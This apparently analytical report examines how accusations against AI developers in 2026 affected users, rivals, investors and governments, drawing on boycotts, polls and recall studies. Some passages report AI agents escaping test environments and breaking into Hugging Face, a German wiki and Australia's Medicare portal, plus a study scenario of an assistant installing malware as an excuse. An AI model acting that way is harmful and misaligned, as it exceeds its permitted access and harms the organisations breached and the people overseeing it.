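People remember the first two numbers, but these measure how unusual the day was, not how many users left. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, but estimates that they averaged three times the normal rate over the first four days. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, an extra eight in 1,000 would have deleted it over those four days. The 13% drop in daily users also overstates the loss, because February 28 was a Saturday, when many people don't work or study. The number of US users was down only 2% from the previous week.

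Claude's in-app revenue rose 28% one day and 25% the next, a total of 60%, and it reached first place in Apple's US app store. These gains were large for Claude, but Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Even if all of Claude's new users on March 2 had abandoned ChatGPT that day, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.2% of its users.

Other analysts agree about the direction of the change but not its size. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* cites an estimate by the firm Appfigures that Claude's US downloads rose by 88% that Saturday and overtook ChatGPT's the same day. Lee's figures show Claude overtaking ChatGPT two days later. Both firms are estimating, since only Apple, Google and the developers know the true numbers. The least reliable count is from the organizers of QuitGPT, an online boycott campaign, who claimed 1.5 million and later 2.5 million participants. TechRounder points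 out that this estimate draws on website signatures and social-media shares, so it doesn't measure canceled subscriptions.

Claude's app store ranking was already rising before the contract. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that the app ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and that it then stayed in the top ten. At the end of February, the app was also widely covered in the news because of Anthropic's own dispute with the government. Some of the people who downloaded it had probably never heard of it before that week.

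Much of the anger had faded by April. Sensor Tower's later estimates, reported in The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, put uninstalls at 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April. But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls would have risen by 78% even if each user had been as likely to delete the app as before. By this rough estimate, a user was about 30% more likely to delete the app in April than a year earlier, compared with two to three times as likely in March.

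By June, ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users, reaching that number faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*. But its share of AI assistant users fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% at the end of May, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). The boycott may have contributed, but a growing product loses market share whenever its rivals grow faster, and these figures aren't enough to tell whether the boycott played a part.

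In April, while uninstalls were falling back, the New Yorker published an investigation that again questioned Altman's honesty. Any effect on users was too small to stand out in the monthly estimates. Some users may have believed the report and kept using ChatGPT anyway, since someone who uses it to plan meals has little reason to stop because the company's chief executive may have misled his directors.

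This boycott is a partial exception to the pattern in share-price studies, where companies lose much only when they harm their own customers or investors. Most people who deleted ChatGPT were not going to be targets of military AI, although some Americans may have feared surveillance. They were protesting on behalf of others, and leaving was easy because many weren't paying and could switch to a similar chatbot in a minute. Even so, the measured loss was at most a few percent.

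### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that two of its own models had broken in after escaping from a test of their hacking ability.

OpenAI had admitted a serious failure that harmed Hugging Face, another company in its industry. If allegations alone caused mass exits, this one should have, but *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes a different reaction. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that the incident would increase demand for cybersecurity, and an executive at Presidio, an IT services company, expected many customers to want protection.

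The clearest setback was one OpenAI imposed on itself. On August 18, four weeks after the admission, it said it had paused model testing for two weeks and slowed development while it improved its security, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold. OpenAI did not tell Reuters when the slowdown had begun.

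OpenAI's revenue grew about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and the breach became public about two weeks into the third. OpenAI told Fortune that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in that quarter. Revenue might have grown even faster without the breach, but business customers, whose systems would be at risk if a model misbehaved, clearly did not leave in large numbers.

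There are a few plausible reasons. The models had been running without some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, so a customer could reasonably see the incident as a testing failure with little bearing on the service it was buying. Customers also lacked an obviously safer alternative, since OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained access to real computer systems. The breach also demonstrated that OpenAI's models were skilled enough to break into a well-defended company. OpenAI has since named cybersecurity as one of its main commercial opportunities, though there is no direct evidence that the breach won it any customers.

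### One week in September 2026

So many accusations were made in early September that their effects are impossible to separate. Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, listed four in about a week. On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company knew about and had not reported. The same day, Forlini reported that OpenAI had changed the published test scores of its new model, Astra, several times within hours of the launch. OpenAI confirmed the changes and called them routine. The other two accusations came next and spread the furthest.

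Over the following weekend, two mathematicians accused OpenAI of stealing their work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. They had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to work on the problem. When OpenAI announced that its AI had solved it, they alleged that the company had searched their usage logs to solve it first. OpenAI denied this, but said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. The accusation remains in dispute.

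Going by the share-price studies, this accusation should have done OpenAI the most commercial damage, because the alleged victims were its own customers. A drug company or law firm that types unpublished work into the same tool could easily imagine the same happening to it, and OpenAI's partial concession gives it reason to worry even if the mathematicians are wrong about the logs.

No public evidence of customers leaving has appeared since. Worried customers could respond less drastically, because OpenAI lets users stop it from training on their data. Someone who changed that setting or kept their most sensitive work off the service would be acting on lower trust without appearing in any count of lost customers, as would a company that sent only its confidential projects to a second supplier.

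On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn.

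Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had given up shares to leave. That makes Coxon's warning more credible, because someone who only wanted attention would be less likely to give up money for it. But Anthropic hardly contested the warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote the next day that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

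Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He did not accuse them of faking that work, as Stanciuc points out, or of hiding a particular test result. People who had followed Anthropic already knew that its leaders took the risk of extinction seriously, so the post should have changed their views little. It gave more new information to people who had assumed that talk of that risk was marketing.

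Ten weeks later, Anthropic completed what Landymore calls the biggest initial public offering ever. The company's valuation was slightly below expectations, but by December 4 the shares were 45% above the offering price. Investors either thought Coxon was wrong or, more likely, that a danger to all of humanity wouldn't reduce Anthropic's sales in the next few years. Customers had no better reason to leave. They could have switched to OpenAI, but Coxon had accused it of the same thing.

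### Did the accusations change people's opinions?

Polls give some idea of how Americans felt about AI before and after September's accusations. Pollsters mostly asked about AI in general, though, so the results can't show whether anyone's opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI changed.

Public skepticism about AI was already high in August 2026, when the Pew Research Center found more of it than in any of its earlier polls (Tangermann, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*). In September, after Coxon's post, nearly three in four Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half thought it would be good to slow AI development (International Business Times, 2026, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*). In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence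 is developing too fast*). These polls do not show how people would have answered without the accusations.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports answers to the same question in consecutive months. Views of AI were 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable in September, then 46% favorable and 45% unfavorable in the first days of October. Net favorability therefore rose by 10 points in the weeks when the accusations were fresh. If each poll covered about 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 8 points, so this one is only just large enough to take seriously. The change may have nothing to do with the accusations, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Coxon's widely seen posts turned the public against AI.

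### Did the accusations stall OpenAI's revenue?

OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn, soon after the September accusations. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports annualized sales of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. The numbers come from a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. OpenAI responded that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified.

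Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its recent rate. A company that earned $4.2 billion in November would report about $50 billion. The measure has no standard definition, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own. Landymore describes a mixture of subscription income and projected customer use of the products, so a few busy or quiet weeks can change the figure.

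A change in accounting also made OpenAI's revenue appear to fall when it had not. In September, news outlets widely reported that its annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure counted sales through partners in full. If a company pays a cloud provider $100 to use OpenAI's models, OpenAI can count either the full $100 or only the share the provider passes on. September's $70 billion and November's $50 billion measure different things, so the $20 billion gap does not show that OpenAI lost revenue in the weeks after the mathematicians' accusation and Coxon's post.

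Accounting aside, it is still unclear why growth stopped. The Journal's sources mostly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. One well-known tester said he "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding instead. Forlini adds that Google's newest model has been taking market share since late November. Amazon's Ergo also impressed its early users, but it came out in December, too late to explain what happened in October.

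The timing doesn't rule out the accusations as a cause. Business customers often need weeks to replace a model, so those who decided to leave in September might not have moved their work until October or November, which would look much like what happened. The sources' explanation isn't conclusive either, since people inside a company may notice complaints about a product more readily than a quiet loss of trust, and customers rarely say why they leave.

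Two details favor the explanation that a weak model, rather than the mathematicians' accusation, caused the revenue shortfall. First, according to Landymore, insiders said that customers had failed to increase their spending, which is different from canceling. Second, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected. A weak model would disappoint both groups, while the accusation should have worried mainly people who put valuable unpublished work into the service, which few ordinary subscribers do.

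The Hugging Face breach could have reduced revenue without anyone losing trust. If the two-week pause and the suspended training runs delayed better models, OpenAI would have had less to sell in the autumn. None of the reporting on the slowdown makes this connection.

The internal target gives a rough ceiling on the damage. If $50 billion is 20% below the target, OpenAI expected about $62.5 billion. If the target was realistic and the accusations explain the entire shortfall, which nobody has claimed, they would have cost OpenAI $12.5 billion a year in growth it had hoped for, without reducing the income it already had.

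Investors have become more cautious too. OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation, which is now $1.25 trillion. The press attributes the hesitation to slower growth and heavy spending, although a funding round is a natural place for a run to begin. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year and, according to a source, has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at this rate, so OpenAI doesn't need to complete the round quickly.

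### Which of these were runs?

| Accusation | First reaction | What moved | What reversed | A run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board's statement, 2023 | Within 2 days | 100+ customers contacted a rival; 700+ staff threatened to resign | Altman returned after 4 days and staff stayed | Close to one among staff, perhaps among customers |
| Resignations and letter, 2024 | Some staff left before they spoke out | A safety team closed; OpenAI changed its exit contracts | The equity clause | No |
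| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Same day | US uninstalls rose almost fourfold; US users fell 2% in a week | Most of the rise in uninstalls, by April | No, a boycott |
| New Yorker report, 2026 | None visible | Nothing measurable | Nothing to reverse | No |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Developer slowed its work within 4 weeks | Testing stopped for 2 weeks; large training runs on hold | Testing resumed | No |
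| Mathematicians' claim, 2026 | OpenAI's denial within days | No known departures | Nothing to reverse | No |
| Coxon's posts, 2026 | Colleagues agreed the next day | Enormous attention; no measured loss of customers | Nothing to reverse | No |

OpenAI's employees in November 2023 were the only large group that threatened to leave partly because staying would have been worse once others had gone. OpenAI was unusually exposed then because its value depended on a few hundred people who knew one another, could count signatures on a shared letter, and all had the same job offer from another company. Its millions of customers have none of these ways to coordinate.

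Coxon's posts reached 100 million readers in a night, so they are a good test of whether publicity alone is enough to cause a sudden loss of trust. But common knowledge matters only if people lose something when others leave. A Claude subscriber loses almost nothing when others leave, and so can ignore what other readers will do.

The Pentagon boycott involved a different kind of coordination. One person protesting alone achieves little, so people are more willing to join when they expect many others to. This is presumably why QuitGPT displayed a running total of participants on its website. But other people leaving didn't put those who kept ChatGPT at risk, so the boycott could last only as long as people stayed angry.

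The later accusations may also have had little effect because the accused developers were financially strong. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had about $130 billion and fast-growing sales, and in the global-games model no allegation short of a catastrophe starts a run on a company like that. So these cases are weak evidence about how a smaller developer would fare, especially one with a few months of cash and a handful of large customers. OpenAI came closest to collapse when it was much smaller, and even then Microsoft was ready to hire its staff and keep selling its models.

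## Do a developer's rivals gain or suffer when it is accused?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 100 of the company's customers contacted Anthropic within days. An allegation against one developer can bring business to another. But it can also make customers suspect that every developer has the same problem, and then the rivals lose business too.

Outside AI, news about one company can move its rivals' shares in the opposite direction or the same one. In July 2020, Intel announced long delays to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell sharply while those of its competitor AMD rose, as Brattle describes. In June 2021, US regulators approved Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose along with Biogen's. Investors treated Intel's delay as a problem specific to Intel, and the approval as a sign of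 how regulators would treat similar drugs. Customers could likewise treat an allegation against an AI developer as specific to that developer or as a sign of similar problems at its rivals.

### Judging one firm by another

A collective reputation is the trust people place in a whole group, such as an industry. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models it as the sum of the members' reputations. People see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge it partly by the group's past behavior. A careful firm in a distrusted industry therefore gets little credit for its care, which gives it less reason to be careful, and the distrust can last a long time. Two groups of the same kinds of firms can end up with different reputations just because their histories differ. The model fits AI developers well because outsiders see so little of any one developer's safety work.

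A much simpler calculation shows how far a customer should lower its opinion of one firm after learning something about another. Suppose Larkfield has an invented rival, Ashdown, and customers think each has a 5% chance of hiding serious dangers. The engineer's accusation raises that figure to 51% for Larkfield. Call the firms' alikeness the chance that Ashdown shares whatever determines whether Larkfield hides dangers, such as the same training methods or the same pressure to release models quickly. If they share it, Ashdown is as likely to be guilty as Larkfield. If they don't, the accusation has no bearing on Ashdown. So:

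new estimate for Ashdown = old estimate + alikeness × change in the estimate for Larkfield

As before, moving to another model costs a company $40,000 and a hidden danger would cost it $100,000. A Larkfield customer that can't do without AI should therefore move to Ashdown only if Ashdown is at least 40 percentage points less likely to be hiding a danger. A second company hasn't bought AI yet and would gain $20,000 from using it, so it should buy only if the chance of a hidden danger is below 20%.

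| Alikeness | Chance that Ashdown hides dangers | Gap between the firms | Larkfield's customer | Company new to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 46 points | Moves to Ashdown | Buys from Ashdown |
| 0.1 | 10% | 42 points | Moves to Ashdown | Buys from Ashdown |
| 0.5 | 28% | 23 points | Stays | Buys from nobody |
| 1 | 51% | 0 points | Stays | Buys from nobody |

Ashdown gains from the accusation in the top two rows and loses in the bottom two. Larkfield's existing customers stop leaving once the firms' alikeness passes about 0.14, so even a moderate resemblance protects the accused firm. When the firms are very alike, both lose, mostly in future sales.

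### Innocent firms that lost business

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests, and the company admitted it. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compares the change in sales at the other German carmakers with the change at non-German carmakers, and finds that the other German makers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the scandal. It also estimates that buyers valued those makers' vehicles $2,057 less, on average, after the scandal.

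The simple comparison counts buyers twice if they switched from German cars to Japanese ones because of the scandal, since each switch lowers German sales and raises Japanese sales. A model of demand can allow for this, so it is worth using both methods. The result is still surprisingly large for firms that regulators had not accused. Those firms had long benefited from the good name of German engineering. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, advises that the longer a firm has shared a reputation with others, the more it needs a plan for losing it.

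The US toy industry had a similar experience in 2007, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and nearly all came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, examined monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. Manufacturers that had no recalls sold about 25% less at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. When a manufacturer had recalled a type of toy, its sales of that type fell by about 30%, more than the average.

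About 78% of the recalled toys had already gone off sale, so parents were drawing conclusions about other toys, not just finding empty shelves. The study's weakness is that it had only earlier years to compare with, not an unaffected group of toys, so something else might have depressed toy sales that Christmas. A general slump is unlikely, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%. The later version, Freedman and colleagues (2012), counts 212 recalls but still reports large losses at manufacturers that had none.

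After a toy recall, parents' distrust spread to similar toys more than to the same company's other toys. When a manufacturer recalled one type, sales of its other types didn't fall any more than its competitors' sales of those types. Freedman and colleagues note that older research on car recalls found the same pattern. Demand fell for the recalled model and for similar-sized cars from other makers, but not for the same maker's other cars. Buyers may not know who makes what, or they may reasonably think that similar products have similar faults. If AI customers behave this way, an accusation about one company's coding tool could hurt a rival's coding tool more than the accused company's own chatbot.

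The third case concerns money managers. In December 2008, investors learned that Bernard Madoff had been running a vast fraud, paying earlier clients with later clients' money. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used a court's list of more than 10,000 victims to find where the victims lived. They followed 3,951 investment advisers, leaving out any that had allegedly invested with Madoff. Advisers with victims near their offices later managed about 6.7% less money than similar advisers elsewhere.

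Gurun and colleagues estimate that the loss of trust caused about $363 billion in withdrawals. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of that. The money had not come back four years later. Advisers whose clients lived in the affected areas were over 40% more likely to close, although only about 3% of all advisers closed in 2009 and 2010.

Madoff's fraud came to light during a financial crisis, and his victims were older and richer than most people, so they might have become cautious anyway. Gurun and colleagues therefore compared areas whose residents were similar in age and wealth, and checked that the two groups of advisers had been growing at the same rate before the fraud came out. Their evidence is the strongest of the three because it compares innocent firms in the same trade at the same time.

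The withdrawals were also local. The increase in deposits at nearby banks faded within about ten miles, and withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, the community Madoff had targeted. People seem to have reacted more to what happened to their friends and neighbors than to the national headlines. A profession could react in a similar way. The mathematicians who accused OpenAI of using their work might make other mathematicians wary of all AI developers, while most other users carry on as before.

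These are well-known cases with large effects, so they probably overstate how far a typical scandal spreads. Freedman and colleagues also cite a 1988 study that found that plane crashes had little or no effect on demand.

### Judging all AI systems by one

Experiments suggest that people readily generalize from one AI system to others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, mostly about AI in government, with 3,724 participants. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

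People who worked in technology showed the same gap of about half a point, and people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalized just as much as those who scored badly. The gap depended on how similar people thought algorithms were to each other. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that each state used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the gap between algorithms and people almost disappeared (4.64 against 4.45). It also disappeared when a person made the final decision with an algorithm's help.

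Another of their studies compared algorithms with brands. Participants thought a scandal involving one algorithm made failure in another fairly likely (5.14), but a scandal at one brand was less of a reason to expect failure at another (4.21). AI developers are brands that sell algorithms, so the effect on a rival may depend on whether an allegation is about the company or its AI system. An allegation that Larkfield's executives lied may do little harm to Ashdown, but if the allegation is that Larkfield's model deceived its users, people may expect Ashdown's model to do the same.

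In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied moral judgments rather than mistakes. In their first experiment, 720 participants read about a chatbot or human assistant that had either followed the normal procedure at work or deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The misconduct raised ratings of how likely the chatbot was to act immorally by 1.9 points on a 7-point scale, and ratings of chatbot assistants in general by 1.2 points. For the human assistant, the increases were 2.6 points for the individual and 0.8 points for human assistants in general.

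Dividing the second number by the first gives a rough estimate of the alikeness in the formula, about 0.6 for chatbots and 0.3 for human assistants. It is rough because ratings aren't probabilities, and the difference between the two group effects (1.2 and 0.8) was too small to rule out chance. But an alikeness of 0.6 would be well into the range where Ashdown loses. In the second experiment, with 684 people, Manoli and colleagues gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. The bad behavior still affected people's views of AIs in general, but no longer of humans in general.

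Some failures probably damage trust in rivals more than others do. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study which found that people infer too much when an AI fails at something humans find easy. The study looked at judgments of the AI that failed. If people carry such judgments over to other systems, a silly mistake by one chatbot could harm the industry more than a dangerous flaw that only experts understand.

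In the experiments on generalizing, people read short stories and answered straight away, and none had to decide whether to cancel a service they relied on. Only 27% of participants in Manoli and colleagues' first experiment used AI or robots at work. Someone who now uses both ChatGPT and Claude may have noticed many differences between them, and so may generalize less. However, the technology workers in Longoni and colleagues' study did not generalize less.

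### When rivals come out ahead

Rivals gain most when the fault is specific to one company and customers can find a clearly different alternative. OpenAI's Pentagon contract met both conditions, because Anthropic had just fallen out with the government over the same issue. The escapes from test environments and Coxon's warning met neither, because they concerned both companies.

If no alternative seems different enough, people cut back or leave the industry. The toy data included too few toys made outside China for Freedman and colleagues to test whether parents switched to them. Madoff's neighbors moved at least 27% of the money they withdrew from advisers to a safer alternative, government-insured banks. Advisers that, like Madoff's firm, pooled clients' money and offered no financial planning lost the most, while those that helped clients plan their finances lost less.

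The alternative that AI customers turn to depends on the accusation. A company that fears developers will misuse its confidential files can download a model and run it on its own computers. That wouldn't help much if the accusation were that all current models sometimes deceive their users. The company would then have to check the model's work more carefully or give the task back to its staff. Consumers mostly care about having some AI service, so they are more likely to switch to a rival than to give up AI.

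Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Once they have a longer trading record, researchers could test directly whether a rival gains or suffers by measuring the shares' abnormal return on days when somebody accuses OpenAI. A positive return would suggest that investors expect customers to switch to Anthropic, and a negative one would suggest that they expect the distrust to spread.

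### Speaking up or keeping quiet

Suppose Ashdown's researchers discover that Larkfield's model leaks customers' files. If the leak comes from a mistake only Larkfield made, Ashdown can win customers by publishing it. If it comes from a technique both companies use, publishing it would drive customers away from Ashdown too. Rivals therefore have reason to publicize faults that are unique to one company and to say nothing about the ones they share. This is unfortunate for customers, who can't escape a shared fault by switching companies as they could a unique one.

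Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements about OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT attacked a choice that Anthropic had not made. A developer would take a bigger risk by running advertisements about models that escape from their tests.

Developers with a small share of the market have less reason to keep quiet about a fault they share with their rivals. If news of such a fault cut sales by 10% in a market worth $50 billion a year, a leader with 40% of the market would lose $2 billion a year. A newcomer with 1% would lose only $50 million, and it would gain $450 million if the publicity won it one more percentage point of the smaller market. A shared fault should therefore be harder to hide in an industry with many small firms than in one with two or three large ones. Customers may discount a rival's accusation, though, because a competitor has a motive to make it even if it is false.

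Firms that are hurt by each other's scandals also have a reason to police each other, for example by agreeing on safety tests and inspecting each other's models. Before the recalls, the careful toy makers would have gained a lot by stopping their rivals from using lead paint. Afterward, they had to follow the stricter safety law that Congress passed for the whole industry. But policing is expensive, and every firm benefits whether or not it pays, so each would like the others to do it. Firms that inspected each other would also have a reason to keep what they found to themselves.

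A developer can instead try to distinguish itself from the rest of the industry. Longoni and colleagues' participants stopped generalizing once they believed that the algorithms were different, and neighbors of Madoff's clients were less likely to leave advisers who had built closer relationships with them. Ashdown could let outsiders test its models and publish their findings, so that customers can judge it on its own record. That would protect it from Larkfield's scandals only if the tests showed a real difference between the two companies.

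## How do governments react when a developer is accused?

A government can stop buying from an accused developer, as any customer can, but it can also forbid others to do business with the developer. Officials have sometimes done this within days of an accusation, before anyone had time to check it. More often they open an inquiry and promise a law, which takes years to pass, if it passes at all.

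### Why officials move suddenly

Suppose somebody claims that Larkfield's model leaks medical records, and a minister must decide whether to block it for a month. Blocking it would cost the country's users $1 million in lost time, while leaving it online would do $10 million of harm if the claim is true. A minister who weighed only these sums would block the model if the claim had more than a 10% chance of being true.

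Ministers also worry about blame. Users who each lose a little time will soon forget the block, while the victims of a leak will ask why nobody acted on a public warning. If the minister feels only a tenth of the harm from a block but all of the harm from a leak, the cut-off for blocking falls from 10% to 1%.

If three neighboring countries block the model, the minister would be blamed more for a leak, because other governments acted, and less for a needless block, because they made the same mistake. If the blame for a leak doubles and the blame for a needless block halves, the cut-off falls to 0.25%, even if the neighbors know nothing that the minister doesn't.

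The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. But fear of blame can also slow officials down, because an official who approved a product has to admit a mistake to ban it. We should therefore expect foreign regulators to move faster than domestic ones.

For a short time, a scandal also makes it easier to pass laws. Another political scientist, John Kingdon, called such a period a policy window. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting, passed during one. On June 25, 2002, a week after a Senate committee approved a version of the bill, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars of expenses. The admission sped up the bill. The full Senate passed it 97–0 within three weeks, and the president signed the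 final law on July 30.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within three days.

| Day | Who acted | Position of the US regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, March 11 | China, then Indonesia | The plane is airworthy |
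| Tuesday, March 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia and Oman; then Britain, followed within hours by Germany, France, Ireland and the EU's aviation agency; India that night | There is no basis for a grounding |
| Wednesday, March 13 | New Zealand, Hong Kong and Canada, and finally the United States | New evidence justifies a grounding |

Investigators had not yet read the flight recorders, which reached France on Thursday. British officials said they were acting as a precaution because they didn't have enough information from the recorders. Little technical evidence came out between Monday morning and Tuesday night, but the number of countries that had acted kept growing.

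Two crashes of a new aircraft model in five months were strong evidence, and every regulator knew about both by Sunday. Officials might all have decided independently to act that week. Independent judgment less easily explains why several European governments acted within hours of Britain, two days after the second crash. Canada and the United States more plausibly responded to evidence, since both cited new satellite data suggesting that the two planes had followed similar paths.

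The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had certified the plane, which the American company Boeing built. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

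The countries that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX early turned out to be right. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Still, the dozens of groundings were based on the same two crashes, so they were not independent judgments.

### Blocks on chatbots

A regulator can block a chatbot quickly, but other countries may not follow. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It returned four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. Several other European regulators opened inquiries, but none blocked it.

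In January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what it did with users' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered a block. Within a week, Taiwan and Australia barred the chatbot from government systems. South Korea stopped new downloads in mid-February and allowed them again in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

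DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, so that part of the accusation was never in dispute. The fear that the Chinese government would read the data remains unproven.

The blocks on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spread mainly among neighboring countries. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and, according to press reports, of children. Indonesia blocked it on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within the week. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, but his social network X, where Grok runs, restricted its image feature in mid-January. All three countries had restored access by early February. Britain and the European Union, where people had seen the same images, opened investigations instead of blocking Grok.

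Officials used existing powers to block foreign companies' chatbots in markets with plenty of alternatives, so the blocks had few downsides for them. They lifted most of the nationwide blocks once the company had changed something. A developer loses little revenue from a few weeks' absence from a few countries. The block on Grok mattered more as a threat, because larger countries could have copied it.

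### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how news of an AI incident reached a government, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On June 19, 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

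OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the incident, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. Another nine days passed within the government before the news reached the prime minister's office. Australia already requires companies to disclose intrusions into their own systems within 72 hours. A similar deadline for AI developers, counted from the day they find an incident, would have saved about 26 days, but it would not have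 sped up detection.

OpenAI admitted the breach but said that it was unintentional and that the company had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament in October. The accusation also drew in Anthropic, a rival that had nothing to do with the breach but had to appear before the same committee.

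On November 10, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", including on developers that don't quickly report cybersecurity incidents. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), one idea was a new "failure to prevent" crime, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

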